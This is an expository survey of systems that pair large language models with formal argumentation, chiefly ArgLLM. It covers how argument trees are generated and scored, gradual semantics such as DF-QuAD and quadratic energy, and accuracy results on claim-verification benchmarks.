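# Combining large language models with formal argumentation for decisions

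## Why language models and formal argumentation are combined

Formal argumentation is a field of artificial intelligence that treats a dispute as a set of arguments, some of which attack or support others, and applies a fixed mathematical rule to work out which of them prevail. Large language models are programs that learn to produce text from very large amounts of existing text. Since about 2023, researchers have been combining the two. In a typical system, a language model writes arguments for and against a claim or a course of action, and the rule then settles which side wins. Researchers hope that the reasons given for a decision will be the ones that determine it, and that a person will be able to correct the decision by changing those reasons.

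### One claim, three ways to decide it

*Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2024) uses the claim that Spain once banned Kepler's works to compare three ways of getting a verdict from a language model. The simplest is to ask the model directly, which gives the user only the answer "false". Another is chain of thought, in which the model reasons in writing before it answers. It produces a passage that refers to the available historical records and again concludes that the claim is false.

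The third way is ArgLLM, which Freedman and colleagues propose. The model writes one argument for the claim, starting from the past controversy over Kepler's works, and one against it, starting from the lack of precise historical records. It rates its confidence in the supporting argument at 85% and in the attacking one at 70%. A formula then computes 75% confidence in the claim from the graph of these rated arguments. Because this is above 50%, the system returns "true" without asking the model for a verdict.

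The example comes from the method's own designers, and a single claim can't show which of the three approaches is most accurate. But only the third system lets a user who thinks that controversy falls far short of a ban lower the 85, run the formula again and see whether the verdict changes. A chain of thought contains no number or other part with a known effect on the answer, so a user who disputes it has to write another prompt and see what comes back.

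### Arguments, attacks and supports

Formal argumentation is much older than language models. Its founding paper, *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (Dung, 1995), starts with an old saying, "The one who has the last word laughs best", and a mock quarrel between two people whose countries are at war. One says that talks are impossible because the other's government does not recognise theirs. The other replies that the first speaker's government does not recognise theirs either. The first then calls the other's government a terrorist government, which would justify not recognising it and so defeats the reply. If the quarrel stops there, the first speaker wins.

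Dung then ignores everything in the story except which arguments attack which. The result is an argument graph, a set of arguments joined by attack links and, in many later systems, support links. A semantics is a rule that determines the standing of each argument in such a graph. Grounded semantics, the most sceptical of Dung's rules, first accepts every argument that nothing attacks. It then accepts every argument that the accepted ones defend by attacking all its attackers, and repeats this step until it can add no more. In the story, grounded semantics accepts the charge of terrorism because nobody answers it, and then accepts the first speaker's opening argument because the charge defends it against the reply.

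The rule does not depend on the arguments' content, so it applies to any dispute with the same structure. *Toward Artificial Argumentation* (Atkinson, Baroni and colleagues, 2017) describes a patient with high blood pressure. One argument is for prescribing diuretics and another is for prescribing beta-blockers, and the two attack each other because giving one treatment precludes the other. The patient also has emphysema, which is a reason not to give beta-blockers, so a third argument attacks the second. This graph has the same structure as that of the quarrel, and grounded semantics accepts the argument for diuretics. Without the emphysema, the two treatment arguments would only attack each other, and the rule would accept neither. Dung's example of such a standoff is Richard Nixon, who was presumably a pacifist as a Quaker and presumably not one as a Republican, so a sceptical reasoner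 draws no conclusion about whether he was a pacifist.

Dung's graphs cannot directly represent one argument supporting another. *On the bipolarity in argumentation frameworks* (Amgoud, Cayrol and Lagasquie-Schiex, 2004) illustrates this gap with reporters discussing whether to publish a piece of information about someone. One reporter says the information is important. Another objects that the subject is a private person and has not agreed. The reply is that she is a minister, and so a public person. This reply helps the case for publication by attacking the objection, which Dung's graphs can represent. But a further reporter remarks that the information concerns public health, which attacks no other argument. Representing this remark requires a second kind of link, called support, that is independent of attack. Graphs with both kinds of link are called "bipolar", and later work usually cites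 *On the Acceptability of Arguments in Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks* (Cayrol and Lagasquie-Schiex, 2005) for them.

Numbers were the last addition to argument graphs, and *How Many Properties Do We Need for Gradual Argumentation?* (Baroni, Rago and Toni, 2018) set out a general form for them, the quantitative bipolar argumentation framework (QBAF). A QBAF is an argument graph with attacks and supports in which every argument also has a base score, a starting number usually between 0 and 1. A gradual semantics is a fixed rule that computes each argument's final strength from the base scores and the links. The root is the argument that stands for the claim or option under decision. Its base score, called the root base score, is either a neutral 0.5 or the model's direct confidence in the claim. In the Kepler example, the two arguments have base scores of 85% and 70%, and the root has a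 final strength of 75%. The older graphs are special cases of the QBAF. Dung's, for example, is a QBAF with no supports in which every argument starts at the top of the scale.

What a base score measures depends on the application. Munro, Bloch and Lesot (2026), in *Aggregative Semantics for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks*, mention uses in which it represents the favourable votes an argument received in an online debate, or prior trust in the argument's source. In ArgLLM, it is the language model's own rating of the argument, so the verdict can be no better founded than those ratings.

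### Why hand-built graphs stayed rare

The theory attracted a great deal of research. Dung's paper, *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, had more than 4,000 citations by its twenty-fifth anniversary, according to a journal foreword of the same title. The theory was used far less in practice, largely because people had to write the argument graphs by hand.

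*Working on the argument pipeline*, a paper from before the arrival of capable language models, shows how much work it took to put everyday arguments into logic. It drew on a BBC online discussion of whether people should be paid to recycle, with 697 published comments. No software of the time could reliably parse most sentences in such comments or work out how one comment bore on another. The researchers therefore worked with 19 sentences in a restricted English that a program can translate into logic ("Every supermarket should pay a tax for the garbage that the supermarket creates"). They added eight rules to specify which sentences are reasons for which, and three constraints to specify which sentences contradict each other. The constraints were needed because contradictions in ordinary language are often implicit. A program can easily detect that "Bill exercises daily" conflicts with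 "Bill does not exercise daily", but it needs a definition of "couch potato" to detect the conflict with "Bill is a couch potato". Researchers call the general problem of slowly translating human knowledge into a form machines can use the knowledge acquisition bottleneck.

Argument-based systems could do well where the knowledge they needed already existed in a usable form. Atkinson and colleagues describe Capsule, which showed family doctors the arguments for and against each drug they might prescribe. It drew on patient records and a standard database of equivalent treatments, and in a trial with 42 clinicians and 36 simulated cases it helped them prescribe better. As of 2017, Atkinson and colleagues knew of no argument-based system in everyday legal practice, although law seems an even more natural application. They attributed this partly to a conservative profession that bills by the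 hour, and partly to the vast amount of commonsense knowledge that a realistic system would need.

Language models supply much of that knowledge. *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making* (Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues, 2026) argues that the need for hand-crafted knowledge bases and domain-specific rules held the field back, and that language models remove this constraint because they can extract arguments from ordinary text or write new ones on request. A prompt replaces the eight rules and the restricted English. But a person now has to check the arguments a model writes, which may use up some of the labour saved. Vasileiou and colleagues leave open whether inspecting and correcting such arguments takes longer than doing the work unaided.

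### What language models lack

The case for combining language models with formal argumentation rests mainly on two properties that free-text reasoning does not guarantee. A language model that can write the arguments could also evaluate them and give the verdict itself. Such a language-model judge is simpler to build than a system that uses a formal semantics.

An explanation is faithful if it states what actually determined the output. Suppose a builder names a round price and, when asked, lists costs that add up to it. The list may be honest, but nothing ensures that it produced the price. Chain of thought has the same problem. The model generates both the reasoning and the answer by predicting one word at a time, and Freedman and colleagues point out that this does not guarantee that the answer follows from the steps. Experiments have confirmed this worry in some cases. ArgLLM calculates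 its verdict with a formula that uses only the scores and the links, so these account completely for the verdict. This guarantee covers only the step from the graph to the verdict. Why the model wrote those two arguments about Kepler, and why it rated one of them at 85%, remains as opaque as before.

A contestable decision is one that a person can dispute at a specific point, with a predictable effect on the outcome. Vasileiou and colleagues give the example of a system that recommends a drug based on two arguments: the patient's symptoms match a certain condition, and the drug treats that condition well. The physician knows of a contraindication and adds it as an attack on the second argument. The system then re-evaluates the whole graph of arguments under its formal semantics, and the recommendation may change to an alternative. An ordinary chatbot given the same objection might also change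 its advice, but it might ignore the objection or accept a bad one just as readily. Freedman and colleagues attribute this to the randomness in how models generate text, which means users can't be sure that a correction will have the intended effect.

Long, linear chats also give people little help in comparing and revising pieces of information that depend on one another, according to *GroundWork* (2026), which presents a tool for building and revising arguments in intelligence, law and medicine. A graph at least shows which arguments bear on which others.

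### Claim verification as the usual test

Much of the experimental work is on claim verification, the task of deciding whether a statement is true, false or, in some versions, uncertain. The statement may come with background information that the system assumes is true. The task is narrow, but researchers can measure a method's accuracy because the correct answers are known. Other decisions can also easily be turned into claims to verify. For instance, a choice among several treatments becomes a set of claims, one for each treatment, that it is the right choice.

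Freedman and colleagues also think that many claims suit argument better than step-by-step analysis. For example, the claim that drinking milk is a good idea when you have a cough does not break down naturally into smaller questions, but people can argue for it (milk is a traditional remedy) and against it (no scientific study has confirmed that it works). Claim verification is tested on questions with settled answers, so success at it is weaker evidence about decisions that depend on what people value, which are among the decisions people most want to contest.

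### Four stages

Amgoud and colleagues were already describing argumentation in 2004 as a process of building arguments, valuing them and selecting among them. Han, Xiong and Ma (2026), in *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*, find much the same sequence in the systems that use language models, with a separate step at the end for the decision itself:

1. Build the graph. The model may write the arguments from its own knowledge, as in ArgLLM, or the system may take them from retrieved documents or from the speakers in a debate. This stage also settles which arguments attack or support which.
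2. Score or rank the arguments. The numbers can be the model's own ratings, or every argument can start from the same value. Some systems rank sources by credibility instead, and let the more credible of two conflicting items attack the other.
3. Apply the semantics. A gradual semantics returns final strengths, while grounded semantics returns the set of accepted arguments. The calculation needs no language model.
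4. Decide. Either an explicit rule turns the result into a verdict, like the cut-off at one half in the Kepler example, or a language model reads the result and gives the verdict.

Mistakes in the first two stages carry over into the third. The semantics does not take into account what the arguments mean, so an irrelevant argument with a high score counts as much as a relevant one.

Systems differ at the fourth stage in whether the semantics determines the verdict or only informs it. It determines the verdict in ArgLLM and in ArgRAG, which builds its graph from retrieved passages. Han and colleagues put their own system, Qlt-Arg, in the second group, along with the fact-checking system ArgCheck and LLM-ASPIC+, which works with extracted rules. In their example, the question is whether a very spicy pepper burned a hole through a man's oesophagus. One retrieved passage is a headline that describes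 a burn. Another, from the body of the same news report, attributes the injury to vomiting. Qlt-Arg scores the body text as more credible, so the body text attacks the headline, and grounded semantics excludes the headline from the accepted set. A language model then receives all five retrieved passages, their credibility scores and a note of which ones the semantics accepted, and answers the question.

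In an advisory design, the model still has access to the passages, so it may recover from a badly built graph. But the design loses the two guarantees that motivated the combination. The model can ignore the note, so the graph no longer accounts for the answer. A person who corrects the graph changes the model's input but can't be sure how the answer will change.

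## From a claim to a scored tree of arguments

ArgLLM is worth studying in detail because it is simple and researchers have often extended it or used it as a baseline. It needs no training or outside documents, only a language model and a few prompts (written instructions to the model). Freedman and colleagues have the model write the arguments and score them in separate calls.

### Writing the arguments

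Each argument comes from a separate call to the model. The prompt contains the claim and an instruction to write "a single short argument" supporting or attacking it, which must address whether the claim is true. If the model finds no valid and convincing argument on that side, it should return "N/A". The claim about Kepler's works therefore requires two prompts, one for each side, and neither includes the model's reply to the other.

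These two calls give a tree of depth 1, which has three nodes: the claim, its supporter and its attacker. For a tree of depth 2, the system treats each of the two arguments as a claim and requests a supporter and an attacker for it. That adds four nodes, for a total of seven. If the model never declines, a tree of depth 1 takes two calls for writing and two for scoring, and a tree of depth 2 takes six of each. *ArgLLM-App* (Dejl, Gorur and Toni, 2026) presents a public web version in which each argument can have up to four supporters and four attackers, so a tree of depth 2 can have up to 73 nodes. The app limits trees to depth 2 to avoid overloading users.

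Freedman and colleagues left some randomness in the model's choice of words, so a second run on the same claim can produce different arguments and a different verdict.

Every argument in such a tree has exactly one path to the root. The argument favours the claim if that path contains an even number of attacks, including zero, and counts against it if the number is odd. In the Kepler example, a reply that precise historical records do exist would attack the attacking argument. Its path to the root would contain two attacks, so it would favour the claim.

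*Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) also has a language model build and evaluate a tree, but its nodes are steps towards solving a problem. One of its tasks is the Game of 24, where the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to reach 24. Given 1, 2, 3 and 4, one node might multiply 3 by 4, leaving 1, 2 and 12. The model pursues the partial solutions it judges promising and backtracks when a path fails. Neighbouring nodes are alternative routes, and an abandoned route has no effect on the answer. In ArgLLM, neighbouring nodes are reasons for and against the same statement, and the weaker reason still affects the claim's final strength. Freedman and colleagues think this makes ArgLLM better suited to claims with no natural parts, like the one about milk and coughs.

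### Scoring the arguments and the claim

To score an argument, the system shows the model the argument and its parent, the statement it supports or attacks. The model gives its confidence, from 0% to 100%, that the argument makes a compelling case for or against the parent. The system prompts the model to consider the argument's relevance to the parent and its correctness, and encourages moderate scores when the model is unsure. An argument should get a low score if it is either irrelevant or false, but the user can't tell from the score which fault the model found.

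The claim has no parent, so its starting score has to be set separately. With a neutral root, the verdict in a tree of depth 1 depends only on which of the two arguments has the higher score. With a scored root, the claim starts at the model's direct confidence in it, and the arguments only adjust that score.

The Kepler example evidently used a scored root. With a neutral root, ArgLLM's formula would turn the scores of 85% and 70% into a final strength of 57.5%, not the reported 75%. To reach 75%, the root must have started at about 71%. The two arguments together raised it by only about four percentage points, and the verdict would have been "true" without them. This matters for the explanation's faithfulness because the tree contains no reason for the starting score, which influenced the verdict most.

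Freedman and colleagues chose 0.5 as the threshold for the verdict because it suits the task, and did not tune it. A neutral root in a tree of depth 1 stays at exactly 0.5 if its two arguments have equal scores or if the model declines to write either of them. The original system then returns "false". *MArgE* (Ng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a later system that merges arguments from several models, counts exactly 0.5 as true, as do Han and colleagues, so the same tree could get opposite verdicts from two versions of the method.

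### How accurate the verdicts are

To test ArgLLM, Freedman and colleagues made three sets of claims from existing question-and-answer tests. They used language models to rewrite the questions and answers as statements, then checked and corrected the results by hand. TruthfulClaim tests whether a model accepts common misconceptions. StrategyClaim requires several steps of inference, such as working out whether Aristotle used a laptop. MedClaim comes from medical board exams and includes background information with each claim. The main experiment used 500 claims from each set, half of them true and half false, so guessing would give an accuracy of about 0.50.

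The researchers ran seven models on all three sets: Mistral, Mixtral, Gemma 7B, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o mini. They also ran the larger GPT-4o on MedClaim, which makes 22 combinations of model and dataset. They compared ArgLLM with three simpler methods:

- Direct question: the model answers true or false.
- Estimated confidence: the model gives a number from 0 to 100, and anything above 50 counts as true.
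- Chain of thought: the model reasons step by step, and a separate call then turns the reasoning into a verdict.

Prompt wording can change accuracy a great deal, so the researchers first ran a pilot on 200 other claims from each of TruthfulClaim and StrategyClaim. They tested three prompts for writing arguments and three for scoring them, using Mistral and Mixtral. With a scored root, average accuracy ranged from 0.591 for the worst pair of prompts to 0.675 for the best. This gap is larger than most of the differences between methods in the main experiment. The best prompt for writing arguments included an instruction to "take a deep breath" first. The researchers chose the prompts for direct questions and chain of thought in a similar way.

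The table gives a selection of the accuracies that Freedman and colleagues report, chosen to show both wins and losses.

| Model and dataset | Direct question | Estimated confidence | Chain of thought | ArgLLM, scored root, depth 1 | ArgLLM, scored root, depth 2 | ArgLLM, neutral root, depth 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral, TruthfulClaim | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4o mini, TruthfulClaim | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
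| Mixtral, StrategyClaim | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Gemma 2 9B, TruthfulClaim | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Mistral, StrategyClaim | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, MedClaim | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4o, MedClaim | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.74 |

Freedman and colleagues conclude that ArgLLM performs comparably with chain of thought, which is slightly generous. With a scored root and depth 1, ArgLLM was more accurate than chain of thought in four of the 22 combinations, equal in one and less accurate in 17. On average, it was about two percentage points less accurate. Many of the individual losses are too small to mean much, because accuracy measured on 500 claims has a standard error of about two points. But the differences mostly favour chain of thought, and on MedClaim none of the eight models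 did better with ArgLLM. Three of ArgLLM's four wins came from Mistral and Mixtral, the models on which the researchers had chosen the prompts. The baselines had the same advantage with those two models, so this may be a coincidence.

The estimated-confidence baseline is a more informative comparison. Its prompt is almost identical to the one ArgLLM uses to score the root, so the two methods differ only in whether arguments then adjust the score. At depth 1, the arguments raised accuracy in ten combinations, lowered it in six and left it unchanged in six. The average gain was about a third of a percentage point, so on this evidence the arguments make little difference to accuracy.

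This comparison also helps explain the largest losses. GPT-3.5-turbo scored 0.67 on MedClaim with chain of thought and 0.57 with ArgLLM, but its estimated confidence also scored 0.57 before any arguments were added. So the model seems to have lost ten points because it had to give a number instead of an answer. Mistral shows much the same pattern on StrategyClaim. Chain of thought also had more space, since the researchers allowed it up to 768 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) but limited each argument to 128.

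A neutral root, which leaves the verdict to the arguments alone, usually lowers accuracy. At depth 1 it did worse than a scored root in 21 of the 22 combinations, by almost six percentage points on average. GPT-4o dropped from 0.83 to 0.74 on MedClaim. The one exception was Gemma 7B on TruthfulClaim, where the neutral root was one point better. Ng and colleagues found a larger gap of about 13 points, but their system used a stronger model to score the claim than to write the arguments, so a scored root also brought in the stronger model's knowledge. Both results mean that generating and scoring a short argument for each side captures less of a model's knowledge about a claim than asking it directly.

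The second layer of arguments rarely helps when the root has a score. Going from depth 1 to depth 2 raised accuracy in four combinations and lowered it in 12, with an average loss of less than one point. With a neutral root, depth 2 helped more often, in 15 of 22 combinations, but the average gain of about one point made up only a fifth of the accuracy lost by using a neutral root. Ng and colleagues found the opposite pattern in their system, where the second layer lowered accuracy by about one point with a neutral root and raised it by about one point with a scored root. Effects this small, which differ in sign between studies, do not justify tripling the number of calls.

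All the models in this experiment date from 2024 or earlier and are far weaker than current ones. Freedman and colleagues took GPT-4o's results as a hint that even powerful models might be limited at writing and rating arguments without special training. The method has not done better in later tests. Han and colleagues ran ArgLLM with a neutral root on debate data, using the much newer DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and measured about 66% accuracy at depth 1, against 74% for a direct answer. In *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (2026), a version of ArgLLM for choices among several options also needed nearly five times as many input tokens as the plain model.

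### How the writing of arguments goes wrong

A design with one supporter and one attacker for every statement works best when there is something to say on both sides, and often there isn't. Any argument against the claim that Paris is the capital of France will be poor, and only a low score can then limit its effect. The model can return "N/A" in such cases, but the prompt sets a low bar for going ahead because it describes a valid argument as one where there is a "non-zero probability" that the claim is true, and hardly any claim has a probability of exactly zero. The attacker in the Kepler example looks like what a model writes when it has little to say. A lack of precise records could count against almost any claim about the seventeenth century, yet the model rated this argument at 70%.

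The original prompt also contained a mistake. In *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification Methods in Argumentative Large Language Models*, Zhou, Dejl and colleagues (2025) noticed that the condition about the claim being true appeared in the prompts for both supporting and attacking arguments. A model that follows this instruction literally will return "N/A" when asked to attack a claim it confidently classifies as false. The tree then lacks an attacker even though a strong one should be easy to write. Zhou and colleagues changed "true" to "false" in the attacking prompt and reran ArgLLM on the same claims.

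The correction made little difference to accuracy. Gemma 2 and GPT-4o mini appear in both studies, and in all 24 settings that the studies share, the new accuracy is within three percentage points of the old one. The condition may have had little effect on what the models wrote. The threshold could also have kept some missing arguments from affecting accuracy. If a model writes neither argument about a false claim, a neutral root stays at 0.5 and the system correctly returns "false". But a user who reads the tree to understand the verdict would still have missed the best argument against the claim.

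Other researchers' versions of ArgLLM can make forced arguments more likely. *Counting Moves, Weighing Voices* (2026) uses ArgLLM as a baseline, with a prompt that requires "exactly" a given number of supporters and attackers and gives the model no way to decline. In its scoring prompt, the model is told to rate how strongly it believes the argument on its own merit, but not to consider how well the argument supports or attacks its parent. A forced argument that is true but irrelevant can then get a high score, which the original scoring prompt was meant to prevent. Results for "ArgLLM" in different papers may therefore come from different methods.

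Ng and colleagues attribute ArgLLM's limited accuracy partly to this "rigid argument generation process". In their system, each model writes up to three arguments about a statement and chooses how many should support or attack it, so it does not have to invent arguments for a side that has none. But the prompts for two of their three models say that most of the arguments should agree with the claim if it seems more likely to be true, and disagree if it seems false. The number of arguments on each side therefore carries the model's initial judgement into the graph, and a claim with three supporters and no attackers does not necessarily have one-sided evidence. It is also unclear whether the freer format improves accuracy, because the comparison with the original ArgLLM changes the models, the prompts and the scoring at the same time.

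Another failure is repetition. *Argument Collapse* (2026), a study of essays on public debates, reports that language models keep making the same main argument when given only the question. In one debate, five language-model essays all made the same hedged point. Asking for variety brought back some of the other arguments people had made, though rarely the more distinctive ones, and added arguments that no person had raised. The study looked at essays rather than short arguments for a graph, but a designer who widens a tree from one supporting argument to four is likely to see the same repetition.

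In ArgLLM, a tree of depth 1 has only one supporter, so it can't contain two versions of the same supporting point. Repetition is more likely at depth 2, because the prompt contains only the argument the model has to support or attack, not the rest of the tree. If asked to support the point about missing records, the model may well restate it. The semantics treats the restatement as a separate reason and gives the point extra weight.

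Freedman and colleagues mention that a system could decide how far to extend a tree by checking whether each new argument is original, but their experiments use fixed trees. Ng and colleagues use a small language model to measure how similar in meaning two arguments from different models are, and merge them if the similarity exceeds a threshold. On average, merging lowered accuracy by 0.8 percentage points compared with keeping every argument. This may be because some of the merged arguments differed in ways that mattered, or because agreement between models is itself a sign that a point is sound.

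The most serious failure is a wrong argument. A language model that writes from memory can state an invented fact as fluently as a real one, and its reasoning can be bad even when its facts are right. In one example from StrategyClaim, Mixtral wrote a fallacious attack on a true claim and rated it 0.9, so the system returned "false". When a user lowered the rating to 0.5, the verdict changed to "true".

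The semantics ignores what the arguments mean, so the main defence against a wrong argument is its score. In ArgLLM, the model that writes an argument also scores it, and the error that produced a wrong argument may also produce a high score for it. Ng and colleagues instead have GPT-4o mini score arguments written by three smaller models. In their example, the three models write nine arguments about the claim that more Americans than people in other countries go to college. GPT-4o mini gives two obviously invented arguments a score of 0.05, the lowest on the scale, so they hardly affect the result. This works only to the extent that the scoring model is more accurate about the subject than the models that write the arguments. Dejl and colleagues let users of their web version upload documents for the model to draw on when it writes arguments, which at least gives people something to check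 the arguments against.

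## How a semantics turns the graph into a verdict

A gradual semantics computes an argument's final strength in two steps. An aggregation function combines the strengths of the argument's attackers and supporters into one number, and an influence function uses that number to adjust the argument's strength up or down from its base score. *On Gradual Semantics for Assumption-Based Argumentation* (2025) treats the two functions as separate choices, so a designer can pair them in different ways. In a tree, the calculation starts with the arguments that have no attackers or supporters, which keep their base scores, and works up to the root.

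### DF-QuAD

ArgLLM uses a rule named DF-QuAD, short for "discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate". It combines the final strengths of an argument's supporters, s₁ to sₘ, into a number S, and those of its attackers, a₁ to aₙ, into a number A:

S = 1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)…(1 − sₘ)

A = 1 − (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)…(1 − aₙ)

A side with no arguments counts as 0. Each further supporter closes part of the gap that remains between S and 1, so S grows with every supporter but never exceeds 1. The argument then moves from its base score b towards 1 or 0, depending on which side is ahead:

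final strength = b + (1 − b)(S − A) if S is at least as large as A

final strength = b − b(A − S) if A is larger

In the Kepler example, S is 0.85 and A is 0.70, a difference of 0.15. A root with a neutral base score of 0.5 therefore rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.575. Reaching the published result of 0.75 requires a base score b of about 0.71, found by solving b + (1 − b) × 0.15 = 0.75.

Suppose a user attacks the argument about missing records with the reply that precise historical records do exist, and this reply has a base score of 0.9. The attacked argument falls from 0.70 to 0.70 − 0.70 × 0.90 = 0.07. The difference at the root becomes 0.85 − 0.07 = 0.78, and the neutral root rises to 0.89. Raising the supporting argument's score to the maximum of 1 would only have brought the root to 0.65. Under this rule, a good reply to the main objection can raise a claim's score more than a better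 argument in its favour.

### Quadratic energy

The other rule that often appears in this literature is quadratic energy. Potyka (2018), in *A Tutorial for Weighted Bipolar Argumentation with Continuous Dynamical Systems*, explains it with a physical picture in which attackers push an argument towards 0, supporters push it towards 1, and something like gravity pulls it back to its base score. The rule adds up each side and takes the difference, called the energy:

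E = (sum of the supporters' strengths) − (sum of the attackers' strengths)

h = E² / (1 + E²)

final strength = b + (1 − b)h if E is positive or zero

final strength = b − bh if E is negative

Squaring makes small differences even smaller. The Kepler example has an energy of 0.15, so h is only 0.022 and a neutral root ends at 0.511, barely above the threshold. The reply about historical records also has less effect: it reduces the opposing argument to 0.39 instead of 0.07, and the root reaches 0.59 instead of 0.89.

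With a neutral root, one supporter and one attacker, the two rules always give the same verdict, because the stronger argument wins under both. They can disagree when one side has more arguments than the other. For example, with two supporters at 0.4 and one attacker at 0.7, DF-QuAD combines the supporters into 0.64, which is less than 0.7, so a neutral root falls to 0.47. Quadratic energy adds the supporters up to 0.8, which is more than 0.7, so the root rises to 0.505.

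The rules also differ in how strong the arguments must be to overturn the model's initial verdict. Raising the root from 0.4 to 0.5 requires S to exceed A by about 0.17 under DF-QuAD. Under quadratic energy, it requires the supporters' total strength to exceed the attackers' by about 0.45.

Freedman and colleagues repeated their accuracy tests with quadratic energy. With a neutral root and a tree of depth 1, every result was necessarily identical. In the other settings, the accuracies rarely differed by more than two percentage points and never by more than five. Freedman and colleagues describe quadratic energy as slightly worse, although its average accuracy across all their settings is about a fifth of a percentage point higher. So the choice of rule hardly affects accuracy in trees this small. But it greatly affects the number the user sees next to the verdict, and that number shouldn't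 be read as the probability that the claim is true.

### Edge weights

In a plain QBAF, an argument's base score has to reflect both whether the argument is true and whether it is relevant to its parent. Edge weights separate the two by giving each attack or support link its own number between 0 and 1. The semantics first multiplies the attacker's or supporter's strength by this weight. A weight of 1 leaves the calculation unchanged, and a weight of 0 removes the link.

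*LLM-based Argument Mining meets Argumentation and Description Logics* (Alfano, Greco and colleagues, 2026) gives an example about a carbon tax. The argument that the tax reduces emissions has a base score of 0.7. An argument about costs to households attacks it with strength 0.6, and an argument about investing the revenue in renewable energy supports it with strength 0.8. Under quadratic energy, the emissions argument has a final strength of 0.712. If the attack and the support each have a weight of one half, the energy drops from 0.2 to 0.1 and the final strength is 0.703.

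Edge weights can also decide a verdict. In a debate that Han and colleagues analyse, about accepting performance-enhancing drugs in sport, the claim is that the side in favour won over more of the audience. A model directly estimated the claim's base score at 0.385. Two rebuttals in the second layer of the graph attack arguments against the claim, on the grounds that emotional anecdotes do little to convert undecided listeners. With the weights of those two edges set to zero, the claim's final score is 0.492 and the system returns "false", but with their actual weights the score is 0.526 and the system correctly returns "true". Across Han and colleagues' six debate datasets, replacing separate scores for arguments and edges with one joint score lowered accuracy by 1.7 percentage points.

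### Cycles

ArgLLM's trees have no cycles, but graphs built from documents or real debates can contain them. For instance, two contradictory passages may attack each other, so neither's final strength can be calculated before the other's. The usual approach is to start every argument at its base score and apply the rule to all of them repeatedly until the numbers stop changing. If they do, the calculation has converged.

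It doesn't always converge. Suppose two arguments attack each other and both have a base score of 1. Under DF-QuAD, the first update takes both to 0, because each faces an attacker at full strength. The next update takes both back to 1, because each attacker is now at 0, and they alternate like this for ever. Potyka's remedy is to change the strengths continuously instead of in jumps, so that each argument drifts towards the value the rule currently gives it and slows down as it gets closer. The two arguments then slide down together and settle at 0.5. (With quadratic energy they settle at about 0.68, with or without the remedy.)

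By 2018, continuous quadratic energy had converged quickly in experiments on cyclic graphs with thousands of arguments. Potyka knew of no graph on which it failed to converge, but there was no proof that it always would. *Change in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation* (2025) still cautions that gradual semantics do not converge on every graph. A system that allows cycles should therefore check that the numbers have converged before it reports a verdict.

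### Saturation and duplicated arguments

DF-QuAD has a weakness called saturation, which shows up when an argument has many attackers and supporters. A neutral root with one supporter at 0.8 and one attacker at 0.5 ends at 0.65. With six supporters at 0.8 and six attackers at 0.5, the root ends at only about 0.51, even though every supporter is still much stronger than every attacker. The combined support S is now 0.99994 and the combined attack A is 0.984, both so close to the maximum of 1 that the difference between them has almost disappeared.

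Potyka points out that a single argument with a strength of 1 makes all the others on its side irrelevant. If that argument is a supporter, S is 1 and A can at most equal it, so no number of attackers can bring the claim below its base score. A language model that rates one supporting argument at 100% therefore in effect rules out the verdict "false" for any claim with a base score of 0.5 or higher, except where a system counts exactly 0.5 as false.

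Quadratic energy has no such ceiling on its sums. In the case of six against six, the energy is 4.8 − 3.0 = 1.8, and the root rises to 0.88. But only the difference between the totals matters, so two attackers at full strength with no supporters have the same effect as 1,002 attackers against 1,000 supporters, although the second dispute is almost evenly balanced.

Duplicated arguments get too much weight under both rules. Suppose the model writes the point about missing records twice in different words and gives both versions 0.70. Under DF-QuAD, A rises from 0.70 to 0.91, which is more than the supporter's 0.85, and the neutral root drops from 0.575 to 0.47. The verdict changes from "true" to "false" although the model has added no new point. Under quadratic energy, the root falls further, to 0.38.

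DF-QuAD combines arguments with the same formula that gives the probability that at least one of several independent events happens. Two wordings of the same point are not independent, so a system has to remove duplicates before the calculation. ARGORA, which combines arguments from several simulated experts, does this with a filter.

A tree makes the problem worse, because each reply has only one parent. If the user answers one version of the point about missing records, the other version keeps its full strength.

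### The grounded extension

Grounded semantics uses no numbers. It accepts a set of arguments called the grounded extension, which is the smallest set that contains exactly the arguments it defends. To find it, one starts with the empty set and repeatedly replaces the current set with the arguments that set defends.

Suppose that a attacks b, and b attacks c:

1. The empty set defends only a, which has no attackers to deal with. The set is now {a}.
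2. The set {a} defends a and also c, because c's only attacker is b, and a attacks b. The set is now {a, c}.
3. The set {a, c} defends the same two arguments, so the calculation stops.

The grounded extension is {a, c}. The argument b stays out because nothing attacks a.

If all three arguments have a base score of 1, DF-QuAD agrees with grounded semantics, giving 1 for a, 0 for b and 1 for c. Quadratic energy gives 1, 0.5 and 0.8, so the defeated argument, b, keeps half its strength. DF-QuAD also differs from grounded semantics when the base scores are more moderate. If all three start at 0.5, b falls to 0.25 and c falls to 0.375. In grounded semantics a successful defence restores an argument completely, but in a gradual semantics some of the damage usually remains.

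Repeating an argument does not in itself change the result under grounded semantics. A second copy of b changes nothing as long as a attacks both copies, but if the graph contains only the attack on the first copy, the second is unanswered and c drops out of the extension. Any unanswered attack removes its target, no matter how weak the attack is, so systems that use grounded semantics have to decide beforehand which attacks to include in the graph.

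### What makes a good rule

Since there is no correct final strength to compare with, researchers judge a semantics by the general properties it satisfies. The most common ones are easy to state:

- Balance: if an argument's attackers and supporters match one another in number and strength, it keeps its base score. If one side has something extra, the argument can't move in the other side's favour.
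- Monotonicity: adding or strengthening a supporter never lowers an argument, and adding or strengthening an attacker never raises it.
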